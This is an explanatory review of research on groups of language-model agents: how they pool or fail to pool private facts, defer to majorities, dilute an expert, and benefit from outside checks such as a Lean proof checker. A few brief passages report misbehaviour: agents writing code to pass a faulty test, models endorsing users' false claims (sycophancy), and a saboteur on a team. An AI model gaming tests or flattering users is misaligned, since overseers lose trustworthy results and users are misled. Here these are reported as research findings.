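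This works only if some of the models lean strongly towards the right answer. De Marzo and colleagues found that the biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across the 100 opinion pairs, so a second model will often lean the same way as the first.

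## Which problems can a group not solve without talking?

Agents that answer separately can't copy one another's mistakes, but they also can't share what they know. If each agent knows only some of the facts needed to answer a question, the group can get it wrong even if every agent reasons well.

Suppose three agents must choose between two suppliers, A and B. All three know that A is cheap and delivers quickly. The first agent also knows that B gives a long warranty, the second that B has a good safety record, and the third that B answers repair calls the same day. If all five merits count equally, each agent sees two points for A and one for B, so each prefers A. If they pooled their facts, they would see three points for B and two for A.

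No voting rule can choose B, because nobody votes for it. Adding agents only makes the wrong choice look safer. If ten agents each know both of A's merits and a different one of B's ten, all ten vote for A, even though B has more merits.

Telling the agents one another's answers without the reasons makes them more confident in the worse choice. Suppose each merit doubles the odds of the supplier it supports. Alone, an agent has odds of $2^2$ to $2$ in favour of A, so it is 67% sure. If it treats the other two votes as independent evidence, each as strong as its own, the odds rise to $2^3 = 8$ to 1 and it becomes 89% sure. But all three votes rest on the same two merits of A, so this calculation counts those merits three times. To get the right odds, the agents have to exchange their facts and count each one once, which gives $2^3$ to $2^2$ in favour of B, a 67% chance that B is the better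 supplier.

### The original experiment

Psychologists call such a problem a *hidden profile*. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. When every student read all the information, 83% of the 18 groups chose A.

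In 38 other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of its good points, a different two for each student. The members of each group together had the full description, and they knew that the others might have information they lacked, but only 18% of these groups chose A. In one version designed to make B look best, 61% of students preferred B before the discussion and 75% did after it.

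Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support their current favourite. The students may also have forgotten some facts, because they had handed back the descriptions before they talked. Forgetting is a less likely explanation for a language model, because its facts stay in the prompt.

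Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that the quality of human groups' decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed, not on how long they talked about what everyone already knew.

### Do language models share what they know?

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profiles for language models. In one task, four agents must choose the safe place to go from North Hill, West City and East Town. All of them know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river has risen to just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. The other two agents hold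 facts that together rule out the tunnel to East Town. The only option left is North Hill, which can still be reached by road.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) and *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with newer models.

| Correct answers | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
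|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 8–22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 15 | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.7% | 43.1% | 95.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | – | 24.6% | 89.7% |

The first two rows show the average of the individual agents' answers, and the last two show the group's answer. Discussion helped most models, but they still did far worse than a single agent with all the facts.

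These scores don't measure how often groups fail at ordinary work, because Li and colleagues selected the tasks for this weakness. They kept a task only if GPT-4.1 agents got it right at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts, and at most 20% of the time when the facts were split among them and they had no discussion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks. People struggle with such tasks too. On three of the tasks, discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

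The agents could fail because they don't mention their facts or because they don't use the facts they hear. To find out which, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The size of the improvement is doubtful, because Gemini 2.5 Flash started far below the 55.0% it had scored on the full benchmark, even though the researchers picked 15 of the 18 tasks at random. But the final scores are close to perfect, so these agents can use the facts once somebody states them.

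Imel and colleagues found the same bottleneck in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A program that searched the messages found only 1.7% of the private facts stated in full. The search would have missed many paraphrases, and the prompt asked for just one or two sentences per message, which left little room for evidence. Even so, a fresh copy of the model chose correctly less often after reading the discussion (25.6%) than with no notes (35.9%).

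Prompting agents to share more helped only partly. In a test on three tasks, GPT-4.1 agents reached 23.3% accuracy at best when they talked freely, and 46.7% when the prompt told them to share all their information. A single agent with all the facts reached 73.3%. Talking for longer didn't reliably help, as accuracy fell to 13.3% when the discussion went from 15 rounds to 20. In Babu and colleagues' experiment, a program that chose the next speaker and asked for new evidence closed the gap for most models, though the scores appear to come from only 45 of the 65 tasks.

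### Do they use the facts correctly?

A group that states every fact may still weigh the facts badly. Imel and colleagues wrote 480 further tasks, varying which agents held which facts. They gave a model all the facts, each tagged with the names of the agents that had stated it. The researchers had decided which agents held each fact, so a longer list of names was no evidence that a fact mattered more.

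The tags still changed the decision. When all four agents held the misleading facts but each useful fact was known to only one agent, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8% of the time with the tags and 97.2% without them. This resembles the mistake in the supplier example, where an agent counts a merit again each time another agent relies on it.

Giving priority to rare facts works well only when those facts point to the right answer. In HiddenBench the private facts point to the right answer and the shared ones to a wrong one, so a summary that kept the rarest facts scored 88.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. When Imel and colleagues made the rare facts the misleading ones, the same rule led to the right choice only 18–40% of the time.

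Some tasks also require agents to calculate with the facts they exchange. In *Silo-Bench*, a 2026 test in which each agent holds part of the data, agents worked out sensible ways to communicate but often failed to turn the data into a correct answer. Their performance collapsed as the tasks became more complex and the groups larger.

### When one member knows best

Groups also have trouble when one member knows much more than the others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with exercises from research on human teams. In one, a crew that has crash-landed on the moon must rank 15 items by how useful they are for survival. Four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or both, discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. One agent had received the reasoning behind NASA's ranking.

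The error is the total number of places the items are out of position. The expert alone had an error of about 15, and the team had an error of about 25, whether or not the prompt named the expert. When all four agents had NASA's reasoning, the team's error was only 16.2. Discussion itself therefore added little error, and most of the increase came from mixing one informed agent with three uninformed ones.

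Pappu and colleagues attribute the loss to compromise. In one transcript, the expert explains that a portable heater is of little use on the sunlit side of the moon, and another agent proposes moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors, and errors grew as teams went from two members to eight. Prompting agents to copy the expert exactly reduced the error from 23.2 to 16.8, still worse than the expert's 13.6 in that test. Compromise also limited the harm from sabotage, so a member trying to spoil the ranking did little damage.

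The same paper reports that teams fell 6.3–41.1% short on exam questions. These teams combined four different models, in some cases including GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. But the 6.3–41.1% is relative to the share of questions that at least one member got right, which includes lucky guesses. Comparing the teams with a plain vote and with their best member gives a more favourable picture:

| Questions | Vote without discussion | Vote after discussion | Best member | At least one member right |
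|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 83% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 73% | 76% | 78% | 88.8% |
| Short factual questions | 44% | 51% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14% | 28% | 29% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | 61% | 63% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Discussion beat a plain vote on all five question sets, unlike in most of the experiments with copies of one model. The most likely reason is that the members differed in ability. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 answered 29% of the questions correctly and its three teammates 12.5–15%. In a plain vote the weaker models can outvote GPT-5, but after a discussion the group did nearly as well as GPT-5 alone. Each set had only 100 questions, so gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, and the experiment had no reflection control. A designer who knew that GPT-5 was the strongest could have asked it alone.

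### Long tasks with tools

Agents that search the web, write code or operate software can divide the work as well as discuss it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six such tasks. In one kind, the agents worked without contact and a program joined their outputs. In the others, they debated as equals, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent. The nine models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

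| Task | One agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so +81% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. Each step in crafting depends on the one before, so the work can't be divided this way. One agent was enough to make a wall, and did it in three steps. A team had one member look up the recipe and another check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

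Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table fits this loosely, but it covers only six tasks, and the statistical term for this effect was no longer significant at the usual level after they corrected for multiple tests. The command-line jobs also show that adding agents doesn't always help when a single agent's success rate is low.

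### Do errors spread or get caught?

The best-known figures from this study are that unconnected agents amplify errors 17.2 times and teams with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produce as they work, and not how much more often teams fail. Across all six tasks, the unconnected teams failed 63.0% of the time, the coordinated teams 53.7% and single agents 53.4%. In the study's statistical model, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success.

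The unconnected teams are also a poor test of independent voting, because the program that joined their outputs did not compare them or take a vote.

A better case for discussion is a task where an answer is easier to check than to find. Suppose three agents each independently solve a puzzle 40% of the time, and those who fail all give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is right 35.2% of the time. If the agents instead read each other's solutions, and each recognises a correct one, the group succeeds whenever at least one agent finds it, which is $1 - 0.6^3 = 78.4\%$ of the time.

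Kim and colleagues' error rates suggest that real agents can catch some of each other's mistakes by communicating. The rate of logical contradictions was 16.8% in unconnected teams, 11.5% when agents debated and 9.1% when a coordinator checked their work. For forgotten context, the rates were 24.1%, 11.2% and 8.3%. Numerical errors fell less, from 23.2% to 18.3%. These figures don't isolate the effect of one agent pointing out another's mistake, since the coordinator also divided the work. Small models can also fail at checking, as the Ministral agents did in Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic debates.

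Errors can also shrink as work passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B revise one another's text in chains. In chains of three, a score for false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, while consistency and quality fell slightly. That drop alone doesn't show that the text had to pass between different agents, because one model might also improve its own text by revising it.

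Adding agents can help catch errors, but it also adds messages, which use tokens. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents. Beyond that, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose.

### Which method fits which task?

Independent voting suits questions where every agent has the same information and similar skill. Negotiation suits tasks where agents can give one another something they lack, such as a fact or a correction. A group needs consensus when agreement is itself the goal. For some tasks, a single agent is better than any of these methods.

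| Feature of the task | Discussion is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent holds different facts that matter | Necessary | On HiddenBench, 30.1% after free discussion and over 90% when agents had to state every fact |
| The agents need a common convention, and any will do | Necessary | In the naming game, 24 agents settled on one letter by interacting |
| Other agents can check an answer | Useful | Fewer contradictions with a coordinator (9.1%) than without contact (16.8%) |
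| Some members are stronger, but nobody knows which | Useful | On Humanity's Last Exam, 28% after discussion and 14% with a plain vote |
| The work splits into separate parts | Useful for combining them | In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% |
| All agents have the same facts and similar skill | Seldom worth its cost | In Bertalanič and Fortuna's six main tests, debate never beat revising alone |
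| One member is a known expert | Harmful | On the moon exercise, the error rose from about 15 to 25 |
| Each step depends on the last | Harmful | In Minecraft, every kind of team did at least 39% worse than one agent |

A task can have several of these features. Three agents investigating a server failure might each read a different log, so they have to talk, but each is also the expert on its own log. Telling them who knows what may then help. In Pappu and colleagues' version of the student president exercise, each agent had private information about one candidate. The team's ranking error was 5.0 when the agents weren't told who knew about which candidate, and 3.8 when the prompt included this. A single agent with all the information had an error of 2.6.

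## Which working rules let agents learn from one another and stay independent?

A designer can let agents communicate but limit how much they copy one another, for example by having them answer before they talk, choosing which messages they read, or telling them whom to trust. In tests, mostly on small models, these rules have usually raised scores by a few percentage points. None of them can correct a mistake that every agent makes, because that requires a check from outside the group.

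### Private answers and anonymous rounds

The rule that takes the least extra work is to have every agent record an answer before it reads anyone else's. Most debates already produce these answers, so they only need to be saved. Answering first keeps the first speaker from influencing everyone else's opening answer, and the saved answers give the group a vote to fall back on. Agents can still abandon their answers later. The models in Qu and colleagues' experiment had all answered alone first, but they gave up most of their correct answers when six peers disagreed.

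The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for expert forecasting in the 1950s, adds anonymity. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, and a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons. The experts then revise their answers over several rounds without learning who said what, which keeps them from deferring to rank or reputation.

For small language models, a speaker's rank is only a minor part of the problem, since Hu and Qu's models gave up most of their correct answers even when the wrong answer wasn't attributed to anyone.

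In *One Axis, No Brake* (July 2026), Yibo Hu ran something close to a Delphi round, except that the models didn't share their reasons. Small open models answered alone and then saw only how many unnamed peers had chosen each option. On questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus 71–100% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 0–32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Anonymity wasn't enough to correct most groups that started mostly wrong, though they might have done better if a coordinator had also passed on the minority's reasons.

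### Fewer or more varied messages

In an ordinary debate, three copies of one argument take up three times as much of an agent's prompt as a single objection. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, try to correct this. After each round, a separate model reads all the responses and picks those that disagree most with one another and with the majority. A program passes these on word for word, together with the majority's answer and a measure of how sure each agent was. With four agents, the average accuracy over six benchmarks was:

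| | Ordinary debate | Vote without debate | Selected messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The method beat the plain vote with every model, but some of these gains are hard to tell from noise. The researchers repeated the comparison with agents that see only some of their peers. This change can't affect a vote taken without debate, yet the smallest model's vote on school mathematics was right 49.4% of the time in one set of runs and 60.4% in the other. The researchers also reported the better of two debate rounds, which favours debate.

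Disagreement accounts for only part of the gain. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% in an ordinary debate and 79.7% with the full method. It still scored 73.0% when the filter kept the most similar answers instead. The filter cut the number of messages by up to 32% but made the debates 3–14% slower.

Dropping repeated answers favours the lone objector and can give too little weight to the majority's agreement, which is evidence if its members reached their answer independently. Nguyen and colleagues limit this risk by always showing the majority's answer.

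Another approach is to vary the opening answers. Zhu and colleagues draw ten answers from a model and start the debate with the five that include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79% to 91%. Selecting for variety can also weaken a correct majority. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong and differ from each other, the selection includes both wrong ones, so the share of right answers falls from 80% to 60%. On the full MMLU benchmark, debates that started from varied answers did worse than a plain vote with both models tested (74.3% against 76.4% for Qwen, and 68.7% against 71.1% for Llama 3.1 8B).

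### Confidence that agents can rely on

If agents say how sure they are, a well-founded minority answer can outweigh a majority of guesses. This requires calibrated confidence, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Zhu and colleagues train for this with a reward based on

$$z\log w + (1-z)\log(1-w),$$

where $w$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that is right with probability $p$ expects $p\log w + (1-p)\log(1-w)$, which is highest when $w = p$. With a 70% chance of being right, it expects $-0.61$ if it reports 70% and $-0.93$ if it reports 95%, so exaggeration costs it reward.

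To isolate the effect of confidence, the researchers trained other agents to combine answers without this reward. Averaged over six benchmarks, the results were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote without debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate from varied answers, no training | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, trained to combine answers | 74.0% | 70.0% |
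| The same, trained to use confidence as well | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Calibrated confidence therefore added about 2 points for Qwen and just under 1 for Llama. Calibration requires a round of training, which a designer who rents a model from another company may not be able to do.

Untrained confidence scores are less useful. When Nguyen and colleagues showed agents a score based on the probabilities of their peers' words, average accuracy ranged from 1.4 points lower to about 1 point higher than in ordinary debate. Discarding the less confident half of the messages raised Qwen2.5-3B's average by 3.7 points but lowered Llama's by 7.5.

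In the system built by Yoa and colleagues, a leader agent consults another agent only when its own word probabilities indicate low confidence. On 500 competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 87.2% this way, using about 1,100 tokens per problem. A vote of seven answers scored 86.4% with 5,200 tokens, and a debate among three agents scored 74.8% with 11,800. The saving in tokens is much clearer than the gain in accuracy over the vote.

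The weakness is that confident mistakes go unchecked. In the same researchers' calibration test, when the model gave every word of an answer a probability of at least 99%, the answer was right 85.5% of the time. The leader would keep most of the 14.5% that were wrong without asking anyone.

### Telling agents whom to trust

Agents could also weigh their peers' views by past behaviour. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) gave six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters questions, each with a user's false claim about the answer. Each model first judged the claim alone and then discussed it with the others for several rounds. In some runs, the prompt labelled each peer from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", according to how often it had endorsed users' false claims on earlier questions.

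With the labels, the majority's final verdict was right 10.5 percentage points more often. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points, and the gain was 14 points on 15 subjects not used in the scoring. Without labels, accuracy fell as the discussion went on. The rule requires a few lines of prompt and one round of testing per model.

The design may overstate how well the labels work. Because the user was always wrong, an agent that opposed every claim would have scored perfectly. The prompt also explained the labels by referring to "the user's incorrect stance", which hints that this user may be wrong too. Even random labels reduced agreement with the user, though generally by less than the real ones. Distinguishing better judgement from simple opposition would require runs in which the user is right.

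Kasprova and colleagues' scores depend on claims that are known to be false, so someone must have had an answer key when choosing those claims. The researchers nevertheless count it as an advantage that the scores need no key. A designer with a key could also measure each agent's accuracy, which is more directly relevant to whether to believe that agent.

### Assigned dissent

A member assigned to object might help a group that agrees too easily, but only through the reasons it gives. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that one dissenter among three peers sharply reduced conformity, but they had scripted that dissenter to be right. An agent told always to disagree objects to right and wrong answers alike, so its objection is not evidence that an answer is wrong, and it does harm if it argues persuasively against a correct one.

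The evidence for a benefit is weak. Yao and colleagues' best mixture of temperaments barely beat ordinary agents. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that a fixed level of opposition wastes tokens once the argument is no longer productive, and proposes adjusting the level during the debate. Yoa and colleagues use a critic only when their leader is unsure of its answer. The critic challenges the answer, and the leader asks for further help only if it is still unsure. Their accuracy figures cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the critic contributes.

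### Mixing models

Different models make somewhat different mistakes, so members of a mixed group are less likely to all make the same one. The usual objection is that weaker members make the group less accurate. Wynn and colleagues found that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. In Hu's experiments on questions about misconceptions, mixed groups scored 60–66%, while their best member scored 71–77% alone.

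Whether weaker agents improve a majority vote depends on how often they are right when the strong agent is wrong. Suppose a strong agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time. If all three err independently, their majority is right 92.8% of the time, so the weaker agents help. Now suppose the weaker agents are each still right 80% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the strong agent is wrong. The majority is then right 89.0% of the time, slightly less often than the strong agent alone.

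Models from different companies also make overlapping errors, so a model's maker is a poor guide to choosing partners. A designer with a few hundred test questions can take the ones the best model gets wrong and choose partners that get them right. If the best model is known and no partner passes this test, the designer should use that model alone. If nobody knows which model is best, the fair comparison is with a model picked at random, which a mixed group often beats.

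### Can a filter undo harmful changes of mind?

Discussion makes agents give up some right answers and correct some wrong ones. It would be convenient to let them talk and then reverse only the harmful changes. Hu argues that this is as hard as knowing which first answers were right:

1. A change is harmful if the agent gives up a right answer for a wrong one.
2. If a question has only one right answer, every change away from it is harmful. A change is therefore harmful exactly when the first answer was right.
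3. Any filter that detects harmful changes thus also detects, among the changed answers, which first answers were right.
4. Models know this only imperfectly, so the filter will be imperfect too.

The first three steps follow from the definitions if the question has a single right answer. They don't apply to tasks such as writing a program, where the old and new versions may both work.

The fourth step depends on measurement. Hu tested signals such as stated confidence, word probabilities and internal activations, and scored each by the probability that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89 across six model families, and they did no better in Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. One filter blocked about 95% of the harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the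 others. Adjusting the models' activations to make them rely more or less on their own answers changed how often they revised those answers, but harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell by almost the same amount.

This evidence has an important gap because Hu's agents saw only counts of their peers' answers and had no arguments to examine. In a real debate, a filter could also use evidence about the new answer, such as the result of redoing a peer's calculation. If the new answer proves correct, the first one was wrong. Hu's equivalence still holds, but the filter is no longer limited by what the agent knows about its own reliability. Hu also counts every change away from a wrong answer as beneficial, even when the new answer is also wrong and blocking the change would do no harm.

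Hu's argument rules out a perfect filter based on what models know about themselves, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Suppose discussion produces 60 harmful changes and 40 corrections. Reversing all of them saves 60 right answers and loses 40, a net gain of 20 over letting them stand. A filter that reverses 70% of the harmful changes and 35% of the corrections saves 42 and loses 14, a net gain of 28. Hu acknowledges that the benefit depends on how common each kind of change is.

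Hu recommends intervening before agents revise their answers. When a panel of peers was unanimously wrong, the models made about 2.2 times as many harmful changes as when the panel was divided. A designer can't tell in advance that a panel is wrong, but can avoid presenting several copies of one model as independent peers.

### Checks from outside the group

When all the agents share a false belief, they repeat it in their private answers and confirm it in discussion. To discover the mistake, they need information that wouldn't be wrong for the same reason. For example, an agent can look up a source, run code, or submit a proof to a program that checks it.

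The value of such a check is easy to calculate for the nine agents in the earlier trap example, whose unanimous answers were right 76% of the time. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, whether or not the question is a trap. A unanimous answer that passes is then right with probability

$$\frac{0.312 \times 0.95}{0.312 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 97\%.$$

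If the checker is another model that makes the same mistakes and accepts 95% of the wrong answers too, the figure stays at 76%. Retrieval can fail in the same way if the source repeats an error that the models learned in training. Running code checks only the cases that someone thought to include, and the agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code to pass a faulty test.

Proof checkers are the strongest case. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof for Lean, a program that checks every step. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the work took eleven days and produced 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The only mathematics humans wrote was the one-line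 statement of the goal.

Anthropic reports that in the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform that kept a shared map of the theorems and their dependencies, so that different agents could work on different parts.

The agents also reviewed one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. The review saved the agents from spending time trying to prove the lemma. The correctness of the final result did not depend on the review, because Lean would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

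The group therefore never had to rely on its own agreement. When the platform marked the theorem as proved, an agent told the project's readers that an independent recheck was still to come, because the platform had checked each theorem separately. The recheck passed, and another program confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one in Lean's main library. That comparison was necessary because a checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem means what people think it means.

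This was a very favourable case for a group of agents because the theorem was known to be true, there was a human proof to follow, and every step could be checked conclusively. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, and there is no comparison with a single agent or with a group that couldn't communicate. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to do the same work by hand, said that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result.

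It also provides little information about questions that have no checker. A group that chooses between two suppliers can look up the length of a warranty, but no program can verify how much the warranty should count. A forecast can be checked only after the event, which is too late for the decision that depended on it. In such cases, agents can check the facts and calculations behind an answer, but any bias they share can still affect the judgement that combines them.

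### What a report on an agent group should state

A single accuracy figure can hide most of what a discussion did. Suppose that three agents answer 1,000 yes/no questions, discuss them and answer again:

| | First answers | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 760 | 770 |
| All three agree | 600 | 950 |
| All three agree and are wrong | 60 | 200 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.9 | 1.1 |

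After discussion, unanimous answers were right 79% of the time, down from 90% before, and the number of questions with a dissenter fell from 400 to 50. A report of only the first row, which shows a slight improvement, would leave out both changes.

The report should also count both the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong. A net gain of 10 could mean the majority corrected 10 answers and lost none, or corrected 100 and lost 90. In the second case, a better rule for when to discuss could prevent many of the losses. The same counts from a reflection control would show how many changes the agents would have made without their peers.

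All of this depends on saving the agents' first answers before they see one another's work. If the system keeps only the final answers, nobody can later tell whether three agents with matching answers agreed from the start or only after seeing one another's work.
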